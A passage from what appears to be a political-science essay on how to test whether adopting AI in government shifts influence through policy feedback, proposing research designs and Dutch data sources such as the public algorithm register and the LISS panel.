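A null result would count against a prediction only if the study was large enough to detect a reasonably sized effect. Researchers should also look separately at groups that might react in opposite ways, as suppliers and displaced staff probably would. Unchanged public opinion would be weaker evidence against the theory, because most people may not know a system exists. But if lobbying, staffing and later decisions all looked the same in places that adopted AI early and places that did not, policy feedback would be a poor explanation of AI politics.

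Offices that automated early might delegate more because their systems had become more accurate, not because influence had shifted. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare offices with equally accurate systems but different staffing levels or contracts. They would also need records of who argued for the decision to delegate, such as minutes, consultation responses and interviews.

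Measuring these effects depends largely on collecting information before a rollout starts. The Netherlands is a good place to do this because it has a public register of government algorithms and a long-running survey, the LISS panel, that asks the same households about politics every year. The cabinet will present its plans for AI in the civil service in early 2027, so researchers have a little time to record what staff and citizens think before the cuts begin.
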